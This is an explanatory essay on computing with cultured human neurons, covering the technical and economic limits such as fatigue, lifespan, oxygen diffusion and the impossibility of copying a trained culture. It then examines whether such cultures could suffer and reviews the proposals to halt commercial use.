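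Repeated use may also wear a culture out. In *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026) placed three organoids on arrays with 4,096 electrodes. They stimulated two of them on five days over a week, with ten pulses per session, and the third only on the last day. On that day, the third organoid responded across about 93 per cent of the array, but the other two responded across only about 10 per cent. All three were the same age, so ageing alone can't easily explain the difference.

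The tired organoids still responded fairly strongly to the first pulse of the day, but more weakly to later ones. Longer rests might restore them, and the cultures in the grid experiment learned better with breaks than without. But a computer that needs to rest costs more per hour of work. The fatigue finding is preliminary, since it comes from three organoids and one control. The pulses were also about 40 times stronger than at the best setting in the grid experiment, so gentler stimulation may cause much less fatigue.

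### Lifespan, size and wiring

A CL1's neurons are promised to last six months, while Schottlender and colleagues give two to twelve weeks for the organoids on FinalSpark's platform. When a culture dies, whatever it learned is lost, and a replacement takes about three months to grow. Longer lives look achievable, since Cortical Labs reports 500 days, and part of the problem is the equipment that supplies the cultures with fluid. Zhou and colleagues used the CL1's automatic pump for only one of their four groups of cultures, and changed the fluid by hand every day for the others.

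Size is a harder limit. Oxygen reaches the middle of an organoid only by diffusion, the slow random drift of molecules, which is why organoids stay so small. For a ball of tissue that consumes oxygen evenly, the largest radius at which the centre still gets some is

*R = √(6DC/M)*,

where *D* is how fast oxygen diffuses, *C* is its concentration at the surface and *M* is the rate at which the tissue consumes it. Because of the square root, doubling the oxygen at the surface increases the possible radius by only about 41 per cent. More active neurons consume more oxygen, which makes the limit tighter just when the tissue is working hardest.

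In a brain, blood vessels solve the problem by keeping every neuron within a fraction of a millimetre of a blood supply. Researchers are trying to do the same in organoids by adding the cells that form vessels or by building tiny channels and pumping nutrient fluid through them. If the channels work at scale, cost rather than biology will limit an organoid's size. Flat cultures don't need channels, but they can only grow sideways, so larger cultures need more chip area.

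Signals also have to get in and out of the culture. A CL1 has 59 electrodes for at least 200,000 neurons, or one for every 3,400. The electronics are fast, with a delay of less than a thousandth of a second according to HotHardware. But when information is encoded in the rate of pulses, reading it is slow because the system has to count pulses over time. In the grid experiment, a choice between three moves carried at most 1.6 bits and took 6 to 12 seconds, so the culture delivered about a fifth of a bit per second, compared with millions for a slow home internet connection.

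Denser arrays already exist, including the one with 4,096 electrodes. Barros and colleagues also discuss optical methods, which use light to control neurons or record their activity. But more channels produce more data for conventional chips to process, which adds to the power and hardware costs that the neurons are supposed to reduce. More channels would also require better codes, because thousands of electrodes are of little use if each message still takes seconds.

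### A trained culture cannot be copied

The economics of AI depend on copying, because a developer pays once to train a model and can then copy it to any number of machines. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, took just under 1,300 megawatt-hours, according to an estimate in National Geographic. A brain running on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, and that energy trains only one brain. The energy that trained GPT-3 would therefore power about 370 brains to the age of 20. Once more than 370 copies of the model are running, each copy's share of the training energy is less than one brain uses in those 20 years.

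Each culture has to be trained separately. A company with a million CL1s would have to teach the same skill a million times, and then again after each culture died or forgot it. Copying a trained culture would mean measuring the strength of all its connections and recreating them in another, and no one can do either in living tissue. Companies could share good stimulation settings between cultures, which would shorten the training but not eliminate it. This seems to be the obstacle least likely to disappear, and it would remain even if cultures learned well and lived for years.

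### Forecasts, and a moving target

People in the field disagree about how far biocomputing will get. Jordan told Spichak that in ten years "biocomputers will be way more useful than quantum computers today". Quantum computers do very little practical work today, so this is a modest prediction, and it leaves open whether biocomputers would beat ordinary computers. Spichak also counts among the optimists Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs, who, like Jordan, has a company to promote. Kagan believes that biological networks handle noisy data better than AI and learn from much less of it.

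Thomas Hartung of Johns Hopkins, who helped found the field of organoid intelligence, expects less. He thinks a biological system that really learns might need several years of training, much as people do, and that this will limit its uses. He also thinks the research could do more good by helping engineers design brain-like chips. His colleague Lena Smirnova told National Geographic in 2025 that living computers were not close to the reliability or scale that mainstream computing needs. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) put the technology "years or decades" away from challenging its mainstream rivals. Even Chong told Information Age that it is "not meant to replace traditional silicon".

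Some firms are already trying something like Hartung's route. In September 2026 the Biological Computing Co. announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, to use brain-cell research to improve AI in data centres, as Takahashi (2026) reported in *The Biological Computing Co. teams up with AWS to improve data center*. If lessons from neurons make AI on silicon chips more efficient, data centres can benefit while the neurons stay in the laboratory.

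Neurons would also have to compete with AI that needs less computing each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, the requirement would fall almost 8,000-fold in five years, and a millionfold advantage for neurons, if one existed today, would disappear in less than eight. The rate may well slow, and it measures computing rather than electricity. But AI developers get these savings on hardware they already own, whereas biological computers would first have to become several orders of magnitude more efficient just to match the brain.

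A sudden change is still possible, since someone could discover a training rule for living networks and AI could speed up biology along with other research. Liu and colleagues note that brain-inspired chips run on milliwatts today but would need kilowatts to megawatts at the complexity of the human cortex, so living tissue may compete best in very large networks. But networks that large would need vessels, dense electrodes and reliable training to work together. Neurons seem unlikely to offer general-purpose computing at a competitive price within ten years, and they may never do so.

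### Markets where silicon isn't the competitor

Living neurons can sell even if they don't outperform graphics processors. A company that wants to know how a drug affects human nerve cells can either test it on those cells or rely on animals, simpler cell tests or a computer model that somebody has to check against real tissue. For this use, it matters much less that a culture produces output slowly and can't be copied. Variation between cultures can even be useful if it reflects differences between patients.

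According to Spichak, scientists already use biocomputing platforms to test how experimental medicines change how organoids learn. Kyle Wedgwood at the University of Exeter uses FinalSpark's organoids to look for ways to restore memory after diseases such as Alzheimer's. Demand for human cells is also growing outside computing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *bit.bio raises $25M Series D as demand for its human cell models grows* that the Cambridge company raised the money to bring more types of laboratory-grown human cells to market. A CL1 costs $35,000, which is an ordinary price for laboratory equipment at a drug company.

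In the other markets Chong names (humanoid robots, cybersecurity and fraud detection), however, a culture would compete directly with software. A robot that is about to fall can't wait six seconds for a culture to respond. Learning from little data might still make up for other weaknesses in some of these jobs, but no published experiment has shown a culture doing any of them better or more cheaply than a program.

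Drug testing could sustain a business with far fewer neurons than a computing industry would use, because laboratories need only enough cultures for their experiments. It could also pay for longer-lived cultures, denser electrodes and larger organoids, since drug researchers want all three. A company that developed these for medicine could then sell them for computing.

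## Could a computer made of neurons suffer?

The neural cultures that companies sell today very probably cannot suffer. No test can detect experience in cultured tissue, so researchers reach this view by listing what the tissue lacks. That list gets shorter as laboratories build larger and more varied tissue. One of the best arguments against experience in organoids also doesn't apply to tissue that exchanges signals with a computer.

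A culture could suffer only if it had experiences and some of them felt bad. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, an analysis of the legal questions, treats experience that feels neither good nor bad as the easiest kind for an organoid to achieve. If only good and bad experiences affect a being's welfare, nobody could make life worse for an organoid that had only neutral ones. A theory that answers whether a culture has experiences, whether any feel bad, or whether anyone could detect them often leaves the other two questions open.

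### What the main theories imply

Scientists don't agree on what makes a brain conscious. *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (Croxford and Bayne, 2024) cites a review that counted 22 neurobiological theories of consciousness. Researchers developed most of these theories to explain human brains, which have a highly connected cortex, a brainstem, a body and years of experience. The theories can therefore agree that an awake adult is conscious while disagreeing about which of those features matters. A culture of neurons has only some of these features, so the theories disagree about whether it could be conscious.

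Cultures qualify as conscious most easily under integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. It equates consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole. Φ depends on how much the system's behaviour would change if it were divided in the way that changes it least. Two unconnected dishes of neurons can be separated without changing anything, so the pair has a Φ of zero. The neurons within one dish excite each other in loops, so any division would change their behaviour. Their Φ is therefore above zero, and the theory implies that they have at least a little experience.

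Tononi and Christof Koch raised the question of organoids as early as 2014, in *Consciousness*. According to Croxford and Bayne, Koch has since suggested that some organoids would probably have enough Φ to indicate consciousness. Nobody can check this by calculation, because there are too many ways to divide the neurons into groups. Ten neurons can be split into two groups in 511 ways, but for the 200,000 neurons in a CL1, the number has about 60,000 digits.

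*Brain Organoid Computing* (2025) describes this as the only widely acknowledged theory on which organoids count as somewhat conscious, and adds that other researchers dispute it. One reason for doubt is that the full theory also implies that kidney and heart organoids have some form of consciousness, as the philosopher Jonathan Birch explains in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (2024). Its proponents also have not explained what makes an experience good or bad. So even if the theory is true and a CL1 has experiences, the theory gives no reason to think that the culture suffers.

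According to global workspace theory, by contrast, many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously at the same time, and a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them, so that memory, planning and speech can use it. Stanislas Dehaene, one of the theory's main proponents, thinks part of the human prefrontal cortex plays a key role in the broadcast but accepts that other animals may do it differently.

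Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, think organoids already show the beginnings of such a broadcast, because their neurons fire in coordinated patterns across wide networks. But a broadcast needs particular content and several specialised processes to receive it. People lose awareness in a generalised epileptic seizure even though neurons fire together across much of the brain. Wood and colleagues also limit their argument to assembloids and organoids with several brain regions, so it doesn't cover the flat cultures in a CL1.

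According to higher-order theories, a system is conscious only if it represents its own mental states. In the version Hakwan Lau defends, the brain monitors its sensory signals to judge whether they reflect the outside world or its own noise and imagination. A culture would need sensory representations and a second process that monitors them, and no experiment has found such a process in a dish.

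Other scientists, such as Björn Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms, place the basis of feeling below the cortex, in or around the midbrain. This region, at the top of the brainstem, combines information about the body's needs with information about its surroundings. On this view, a culture of cortical neurons lacks the tissue that feeling depends on. Scientists who favour the cortex usually agree that a human brain needs its brainstem to be conscious, but they think the brainstem plays only a supporting role, which Birch compares to that of a power cable.

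Birch notes that people who think feeling depends on the cortex have more reason to worry about cortical organoids than people who think it depends on the midbrain. In debates about fish and insects, by contrast, the midbrain theorists tend to take animal sentience more seriously.

Some philosophers go further and argue that experience requires a living body in an environment. Croxford and Bayne quote Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli, who compare a brain without a body to a stomach outside one. The stomach may go through the same internal changes as before, but it isn't digesting anything.

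The table applies these views to three kinds of tissue, assuming that none of them has a body or a link to a computer.

| Theory | Flat cortical culture | Assembloid with several cortical regions | Organoid with a working midbrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Some experience | Some experience | Some experience |
| Global workspace | None | Possible, if regions broadcast to one another | None from the midbrain alone |
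| Higher-order | None | Unlikely | None from the midbrain alone |
| Midbrain | None | None | Likely, though disputed |
| Embodiment | None | None | None |

Birch thinks that if midbrain theorists such as Merker are right, a working midbrain that regulated arousal and produced sleep-wake cycles would probably be sentient. Croxford and Bayne reply that, in Merker's theory, the midbrain matters for sentience because it combines signals from the body with signals from the world, and isolated midbrain tissue would have no such signals to combine.

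### What today's tissue lacks

Scientists, ethicists and lawyers met at the Asilomar Conference in California in November 2025 to discuss how to oversee organoid research. The conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* describes current organoids as unlikely to be sentient or conscious. They lack the two-way connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, that many researchers consider essential to consciousness in mammals. Unless transplanted into an animal, they also have no sense organs, muscles or internal environment to keep stable.

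A flat culture of cortical neurons lacks even more, including the midbrain cells that release dopamine and the circuits that animals use to learn what is good or bad for them. These gaps matter most for suffering, because tissue without these cells and circuits could conceivably have some experience but would still need some way to make it unpleasant.

The tissue is also immature. In *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026) write that organoids grown with current methods do not develop past the stage of parts of an early prenatal brain. They also place flat cultures and organoids on a single spectrum, since some treatments give flat cultures complex activity too. Brett Kagan works for Cortical Labs, but the paper has 30 authors from many institutions, and independent biologists agree that the tissue is immature. In *Brain Organoids*, Wang,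 Mao and colleagues (2026) conclude that organoids' abilities mainly reflect early development.

Neuroscientists have also kept slices of cortex alive in dishes for decades without anyone suggesting that the slices might be sentient. Birch thinks this justifies doubting by default that isolated tissue is sentient, though evidence could overturn that doubt.

### Islands of awareness

A culture of neurons might be conscious even if it has no input or output. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) called conscious states "islands of awareness" if sensory input doesn't shape them and movement can't express them. They proposed looking for these islands in brains kept alive outside the skull, in organoids, and in parts of the brain that surgeons have disconnected.

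Disconnected brain tissue provides the best evidence so far. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by disconnecting the damaged part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain. They leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2025) compared brain-wave recordings from 10 children before and after the operation.

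The children were awake during the recordings, but after surgery their isolated cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep. The researchers also measured how steeply the signal weakened from slow to fast frequencies, which tracks the level of consciousness in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. In nine of the 10 children, this measure in the isolated cortex fell outside the range for healthy children who were awake. Typical values matched those of medium to deep sleep. Some of the recordings were made three years after the operation.

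This doesn't prove that the isolated cortex feels nothing, since people sometimes report dreams when woken from deep sleep. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) report some evidence that it might feel something. They scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy and could analyse the isolated hemisphere in eight of them. In those eight, parts of a network that is active when people daydream or remember still worked together. Bauer and colleagues consider this activity necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues had already pointed out that the network also persists in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so the finding is only weak evidence that the hemisphere is aware.

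An isolated hemisphere has billions of neurons, a blood supply and often years of experience from before the operation. If even this tissue enters something like permanent deep sleep once it is cut off from the brainstem, a few hundred thousand young neurons that never had a brainstem are much less likely to experience anything.

Croxford and Bayne give a more general argument, which applies to organoids with no sensory input and no way to move anything. They claim that a brain has a real chance of being conscious only if it has a history of having a body and interacting with the world. People can dream with almost no sensory input, but their brains developed in bodies. Croxford and Bayne use cataracts to show how much that history matters. A child born with cataracts in both eyes never gains fully normal vision if surgeons remove them only after the age of 10. An adult who develops cataracts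 and has them removed decades later sees normally at once, because their brain had already learned to see.

Croxford and Bayne's other argument concerns representation. Most theories of consciousness hold that experiences represent something, such as a red apple or an injured foot. They argue that a pattern represents something only if some system uses it that way. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but it isn't a word unless somebody reads it. Similarly, firing in an organoid could resemble firing in a brain that sees or feels something without representing anything.

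Croxford and Bayne's argument about history seems stronger than they need for some cases and weaker than they need for others. It makes experience in an isolated organoid implausible on most theories but, as they acknowledge, it can't persuade anyone who accepts integrated information theory. It also relies on the fact that every brain known to be conscious has had a body, but until recently nobody could have observed brain-like tissue without one.

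### Bees, brain waves and growing complexity

Small size alone is a poor reason to doubt that a culture could suffer, though sceptics sometimes cite it. According to the Asilomar Conference, organoids can now contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain. Wood and colleagues put the number at tens of millions, but the lower figure fits better with the Nuffield Council's several million cells per organoid, not all of which are neurons. A CL1 has 200,000 to 800,000 neurons, more than a fruit fly (about 140,000) but fewer than a bee.

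Many scientists now take the possibility of sentience in bees seriously, so a bee's million or so neurons might be enough if they are organised in the right way. But the number alone may not be enough. The human cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion, yet it doesn't seem to produce experience. Birch notes that people born without one have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally. Scientists suspect that bees are sentient because of how they behave and how their brains combine information from the senses, whereas a culture of a million neurons has only the number in common with a bee's brain.

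The electrical activity of organoids is harder to dismiss. In 2019 Cleber Trujillo and colleagues grew cortical organoids for 10 months and recorded their activity every week. The neurons alternated between long silences and short bursts of synchronised firing, and the bursts became stronger and more frequent as the organoids aged. Recordings of premature babies' brains show a similar trend. A statistical model trained only on the babies' recordings estimated the age of organoids older than 25 weeks better than chance.

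Birch calls the result a "wake-up call" but warns against taking it as proof that the organoids were equivalent to babies' brains. The model relied on whatever similarities it could detect, so large differences could remain. Croxford and Bayne add that this pattern of bursts and silences may only prepare a brain for later development, without producing any experience. In their work on hemispherotomy, Colombo and colleagues note that small isolated pieces of animal cortex also alternate between bursts and long silences. The pattern may be what young or isolated cortex does when it receives little input.

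Organoids are also gaining some of the features that sceptics list as missing. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* describes organoids that survived for more than nine months and grew light-responsive cells resembling the eye's light detectors. Birch mentions others that developed the beginnings of eyes, and some that connected to a mouse's spinal cord and made nearby muscle contract. In 2019 researchers fused organoids of the thalamus and the cortex into an assembloid, and the two grew connections in both directions. The Asilomar report's point that organoids lack connections to the thalamus is therefore true of typical organoids but not of every assembloid.

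Wood and colleagues argue from this trend that the burden of proof should shift to sceptics. Since heart organoids start to beat once they mature, they say, sceptics should explain why brain organoids would develop many of the brain's functions but never consciousness. The analogy is weak, because a single heart muscle cell can beat on its own, while nobody has shown that a single neuron can have an experience. The cataract example also suggests that some brain functions never develop properly without the right input, even if the cells are healthy. But Wood and colleagues do have a point against sceptics who say that organoids could never become conscious, because the parts organoids lack today can't support that conclusion if laboratories are adding them.

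### The pain-pathway assembloid

The 2025 assembloid that models how pain signals reach the cortex might seem the most worrying case. Kim and colleagues in Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford University built it from organoids representing sensory neurons, the spinal cord, the thalamus and the cortex. When they applied capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, to the sensory neurons, activity spread from one organoid to the next.

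Nociception is the detection and signalling of possible damage. Pain is an unpleasant experience, and either can occur without the other. During surgery under general anaesthesia, nerve endings still detect the cut and the spinal cord still relays the signal, but the patient feels nothing. Someone with phantom limb pain may feel pain in a foot that no longer exists and so can't send signals.

Even in an awake person, a signal reaching the cortex doesn't fully explain why pain is unpleasant. The brain regions that register where a pain is and how strong it is are partly different from those that make it distressing. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia can recognise and describe pain, but it doesn't bother them. The Stanford assembloid models the pathway that carries information about touch and damage, but not the wider network that makes pain distressing.

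The experiment shows that researchers can build a working sensory route, which removes one practical obstacle to building tissue that might feel pain. It doesn't show that this tissue felt pain, and it probably didn't. Suffering doesn't require a pain pathway, however. Koplin and Savulescu (2019), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, suggest that a conscious organoid might suffer from sensory deprivation, even though the brain itself has no pain receptors.

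### Could closed-loop training be unpleasant?

DishBrain's cultures improved when every miss triggered random pulses. If an animal changed its behaviour to avoid a stimulus, most people would suspect that it disliked the stimulus, so it is reasonable to ask whether the cultures disliked the pulses.

The pulses themselves are not obviously painful. Similar pulses signaled the ball's position to the cultures. When surgeons stimulate the cortex of awake patients, the patients usually report tingling or flashes of light, or a limb moves, and they rarely feel pain. A pulse has no fixed feeling, because its effect depends on the circuits it reaches.

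The unpredictability of the pulses is a better reason for concern. Solms uses ideas related to the free energy principle to explain emotion and argues that unpleasant feelings reflect growing uncertainty about whether an organism can meet its needs. If something like this were true of a culture, random noise would be a very effective way to make it uncomfortable. But Solms's theory concerns the needs of a body and gives the brainstem the central role. A CL1's pumps feed the culture whether or not it hits the ball, so the noise doesn't threaten anything it needs.

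The cultures can also adapt without disliking anything. If random pulses merely disrupt the firing that came before them, patterns that lead to hits will last longer than patterns that lead to misses. Humans, too, can respond usefully without awareness. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) give the example of blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can respond to objects they say they can't see.

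If the noise were aversive, we might expect a culture to avoid it in more than one setting. A culture that had learned to prevent noise by moving a paddle up might learn faster when a different group of neurons controlled the paddle, or when a different response prevented the noise. Nobody has shown this, and DishBrain's cultures did not reliably keep their improvement from one day to the next. Their behaviour looks more like a temporary change in a network than a lasting preference.

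Training also doesn't have to include a signal that the tissue tries to avoid. In the pole-balancing experiments at Santa Cruz, researchers followed poor attempts with bursts of pulses to change the connections between neurons. This method didn't depend on the tissue finding the bursts unpleasant. Even if one kind of training turned out to hurt, another might not.

### Does a simulated world make sentience likelier?

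Croxford and Bayne make the best-developed case against organoid consciousness, but they explicitly exclude tissue connected to a computer or robot. They say there may be a strong case for precautions with such assembloids. Their argument therefore largely doesn't apply to biological computing, which sends signals into the tissue and uses what comes out.

How much this matters depends on the kind of computing. In reservoir computing, only the program outside the tissue has to treat the activity as representing something. By Croxford and Bayne's standard, the tissue in the Braille organoids, for example, was more like the seaweed than the reader, because nothing in it had to use the spikes as signs for letters.

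Closed-loop training comes closer to what they require, because the culture's firing affects its next input. In Pong, some of the tissue's activity might eventually represent the ball, because the network would use it to control the paddle. This has not been shown, since a simple link between input and output could also explain the cultures' modest scores.

The link is also much more limited than the one a body provides. The games sent information in through a few electrodes and allowed only two or three moves. A baby spends months moving its limbs and feeling the results while its brain develops, but these cultures formed most of their connections before their sessions began. Most importantly, the simulated body had no needs, whereas an animal's brain has to keep the animal fed, warm and unharmed. Midbrain theorists think that feelings exist to help it do this.

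Connecting neurons to a simple game therefore seems to raise the chance of sentience only slightly, and on some theories not at all. A more elaborate setup could raise it more. Suppose engineers grew an assembloid inside a simulated body from its first weeks, gave it a midbrain region, and let its firing control its supply of nutrients. Its activity would then affect its survival, and several of the usual arguments against sentience would no longer apply. No company is known to be building this. But researchers already hope that more brain regions and longer training will help cultures remember what they learn, so commercial work could move some way in this direction without anyone intending to create sentience.

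### Why the proposed tests are weak

The best-known candidate for a test is the perturbational complexity index, which Massimini and colleagues developed for people with brain injuries who can't respond. Doctors send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the brain's electrical response. A computer turns the recording into a grid, with a 1 wherever a part of the cortex responds clearly at a given moment and a 0 everywhere else. It then measures how hard the grid is to compress:

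*PCI = c · log₂(L) / (L · H)*.

*c* is the number of distinct patterns the compression program finds, and *L* is the number of entries in the grid. *H* corrects for the mix of ones and zeros, so that a response doesn't score highly just because it is large. In deep sleep, the response usually stays near the pulse or spreads in a simple, repetitive wave, and both are easy to compress. In an awake or dreaming person, it spreads widely and differs from place to place, so the score is higher.

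Researchers could run a version of this test on a culture on a multielectrode array, with an electrical pulse in place of the magnetic one. Croxford and Bayne cite work that has measured this kind of complexity in cortical cultures. But the score would be hard to interpret. Researchers worked out which scores indicate consciousness by testing people who could say whether they had been conscious, which no culture can do. A score from 59 electrodes spread over a few square millimetres may also mean something quite different from the same score for a whole brain. *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, a reply by Cecconi, Laureys and Annen to Bayne, Seth and Massimini, makes the related objection that a high score might show only that the cortical tissue is complex.

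A low score would be easier to interpret, but only for people who accept that consciousness requires this kind of complexity. Neither a high nor a low score would show whether a culture's experience was pleasant or unpleasant, because the index is designed to separate conscious from unconscious states.

Other medical tests have similar limits. Some brain-injured patients who can't move show awareness by imagining an activity when a doctor asks them to, but a culture can't understand the request. Doctors also look for a late brain response to an unexpected sound in a regular sequence. Croxford and Bayne rule this test out for isolated organoids because organoids can't hear. An experimenter could instead give a culture on an array an unexpected pulse, but any response might come from fatigue, since neurons that have responded to the same pulse many times often respond more strongly to a new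 one.

Animal researchers rely more on behaviour, such as whether an injured animal tends its wound, gives up food to avoid a harmful stimulus, or chooses a place where it can get a painkiller. An isolated organoid can't do any of these things. A culture connected to a game can do something similar, but the experimenter decides which neurons' activity counts as "move away", and software may produce much of the behaviour. A non-living gel can control a Pong paddle too. Testing a culture with painkillers or anaesthetics doesn't solve the problem, because many of these drugs directly reduce the firing of neurons. If a drug weakened the culture's response to a "punishing" signal, reduced firing might be the only reason.

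A negative result would also be hard to interpret. Birch notes that an organoid connected to muscles might fail a behavioural test because it couldn't coordinate them, even if it could feel.

The Asilomar Conference proposes comparing organoids with simple animals that show clear signs of sentience. Researchers could track the tissue's size, lasting rhythms and responses, and any signs that it represents its own internal state. This would be more useful than counting neurons, and it could reveal that a new assembloid differs greatly from earlier ones. But scientists still disagree about which animals are sentient, and they judge them partly by behaviour that cultures don't have.

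Organoids also vary too much for one comparison to settle the matter. Bees of the same species have much the same brain regions in the same places, but when researchers let organoids organise themselves without much guidance, some regions can appear twice and others not at all. Finding no sign of experience in one of these organoids would be weak evidence about the next, even if both came from the same donor and batch.

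## Why do some people want commercial use halted now?

No test can detect when a neural culture begins to feel something. A government that waited for proof might therefore act only after companies had sold large numbers of cultures that could suffer. A few campaigners want to halt commercial use before that happens, though they don't claim that today's cultures can suffer. They predict that companies will build more brain-like tissue if customers pay for it, and that a large industry will be very hard to close.

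### The campaigners' argument

The main campaigner writes as Novel Minds Project on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. The pseudonymous author's first post about Cortical Labs introduced the phrase "brain farming" for selling new forms of consciousness as computing power. A second post proposed a worldwide ban on commercial use. In March 2026, after DayOne announced its plans for biological data centres, the author published *Brain Farming is No Longer Hypothetical*, which asks for an immediate moratorium. Together, the posts make this argument:

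1. Living neurons are the only computing material known to support conscious experience, since human brains do.
2. Today's cultures probably have no moral status, but nobody knows how much more complex they would have to become to acquire it.
3. Customers pay for more capable systems, so companies will compete to build larger and more complex tissue.
4. Preventing an industry is much easier than dismantling one, because an established industry has investors, customers and lobbyists to defend it.
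5. Regulated research can deliver the scientific benefits without commercial sales.
6. Governments should therefore stop commercial use now and let regulated research continue.

The author doesn't regard present systems as "sentience candidates", Jonathan Birch's term for beings whose sentience is uncertain but a realistic enough possibility to call for precautions. In the posts, the author expresses high confidence that people should act now to prevent a brain-farming industry, but much less confidence that a global ban is the right way to do it.

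One reader of the March post preferred a tax on biological computing, with the revenue reserved for research into its ethics. The author replied that a moratorium might not be enough in the long run, but that no regulator can currently enforce the alternatives. A moratorium would need an enforcer too, but compliance would be easier to check, because an inspector would only need to establish whether a company was selling neural computing, not how much tax it owed.

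The claim about neurons is true, but the cerebellum suggests that a large number of neurons isn't enough for experience. The claim does show that the material itself is no obstacle to experience, which nobody can say with confidence about silicon.

The prediction about markets is plausible. Stan quotes Hon Weng Chong of Cortical Labs, who says the Singapore prototype "shifts the conversation from research to commercial application", and researchers already expect tissue with several brain regions to learn better. But customers will pay for complexity only if it does something useful at a price they accept, and neurons may never compete with silicon. If they don't, the industry that worries the campaigners won't appear even without a moratorium.

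A commercial moratorium would also not restrict the laboratories that make the most brain-like tissue. Cortical Labs sells flat cultures, whereas the assembloid that models the pain pathway came from Stanford University. Stopping sales would therefore limit the number of cultures much more than their complexity. That makes sense if the main fear is suffering on an enormous scale, but it does little to address worries about the first tissue that can suffer, because that tissue may well be grown in a university.

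### Earlier calls to restrict research

Other critics have targeted research itself. The first forum post reports that "some scientists" wanted research like DishBrain "strictly curtailed". The phrase "strictly curtailed" comes from *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023), whose authors work in bioethics, theology and the humanities, not in neuroscience laboratories. They want limits on the number and types of neurons in such experiments, and on the experiments' purpose and length, until there is some consensus about what consciousness is, how to measure it and how much suffering people are prepared to accept in these systems. They think a moratorium on all related research "may be a step too far".

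Milford and colleagues combine the free energy principle, which the DishBrain team used to explain its results, with Solms's theory that growing uncertainty feels unpleasant. If both are right, a more complex DishBrain might feel bad whenever its predictions failed. Milford and colleagues don't find clear evidence that the existing system suffered.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the free energy principle to feeling. A scientist can believe that neurons act to make their inputs more predictable without believing that failing feels bad to them, and Milford and colleagues acknowledge that the principle didn't start out as a theory of consciousness. Their paper shows that one theory allows for suffering in a future system, but not that the DishBrain team is committed to that theory.

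In *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger had already proposed a much broader halt, a worldwide ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that science has no good theory of consciousness or suffering, so nobody can calculate the risk of an "explosion" of artificial suffering. Because such an explosion could be vast and irreversible, he considers it wrong to risk one without very good reasons. He also wants more research into what suffering is, and expects the results to refine the ban, end it early or extend it beyond 2050.

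The three proposals differ most in how they treat research.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would allow | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milford and colleagues | Research that exceeds limits on neurons, purpose and duration | Research within the limits | Some consensus on consciousness, measurement and acceptable suffering |
| Metzinger | Research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it | Research into the risk and into the nature of suffering | 2050, unless new findings change the date |
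| Novel Minds Project | Commercial computing with neural tissue | Regulated research | Adequate safeguards exist |

It isn't clear that Metzinger's ban would cover a CL1. His paper is about "post-biotic" systems and describes synthetic phenomenology as consciousness on artificial hardware, while a CL1 combines artificial hardware with living human cells. Milford and colleagues apply the argument to neural cultures anyway, using Metzinger's four conditions for suffering. According to Metzinger, a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself that makes an experience feel like its own, is in a state it wants to end, and can't step back from that state and recognise it as a product of its own mind. Meeting all four conditions might not be enough.

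Milford and colleagues think it "not entirely unreasonable" to consider that DishBrain has a rudimentary self-model, because self-models help organisms adapt and the cultures adapted. This is their least convincing step, because the polymer gel that controlled a Pong paddle also changed in response to the game, and nobody thinks the gel has a model of itself.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects Metzinger's proposal as unsound, arguing that it rests on a category error common in discussions of AI. If the error is applying ideas about living minds to machines, the objection is weaker when the machine contains living neurons.

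Metzinger warns that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be what first creates it. This risk also affects the forum proposal. Any plan that exempts laboratories has to accept it or add limits like those in *Playing Brains*.

### Factory farming and lock-in

Novel Minds Project uses factory farming as its main example of an industry that is hard to end. According to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*, people eat about 69 billion chickens and 1.5 billion pigs a year. Many people who eat these animals dislike how farms treat them, but campaigners still have to overcome habit, farmers' dependence on the income and a well-organised lobby. One reader of the forum posts thought the public would support a ban if someone proposed animal farming as a new industry today.

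Money can also influence what people are willing to believe. The March post argues that every dollar invested in a biological data centre depends on the assumption that the tissue doesn't matter morally. Companies would have to test this assumption when it would be most expensive to give up. An earlier post quotes Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs as saying that consciousness in these systems is very unlikely, but that people already experiment on conscious animals and eat them. Kagan was pointing out that consciousness alone doesn't determine what people may do to a creature. The author takes the remark as a sign that the company might carry on even if its cultures could suffer.

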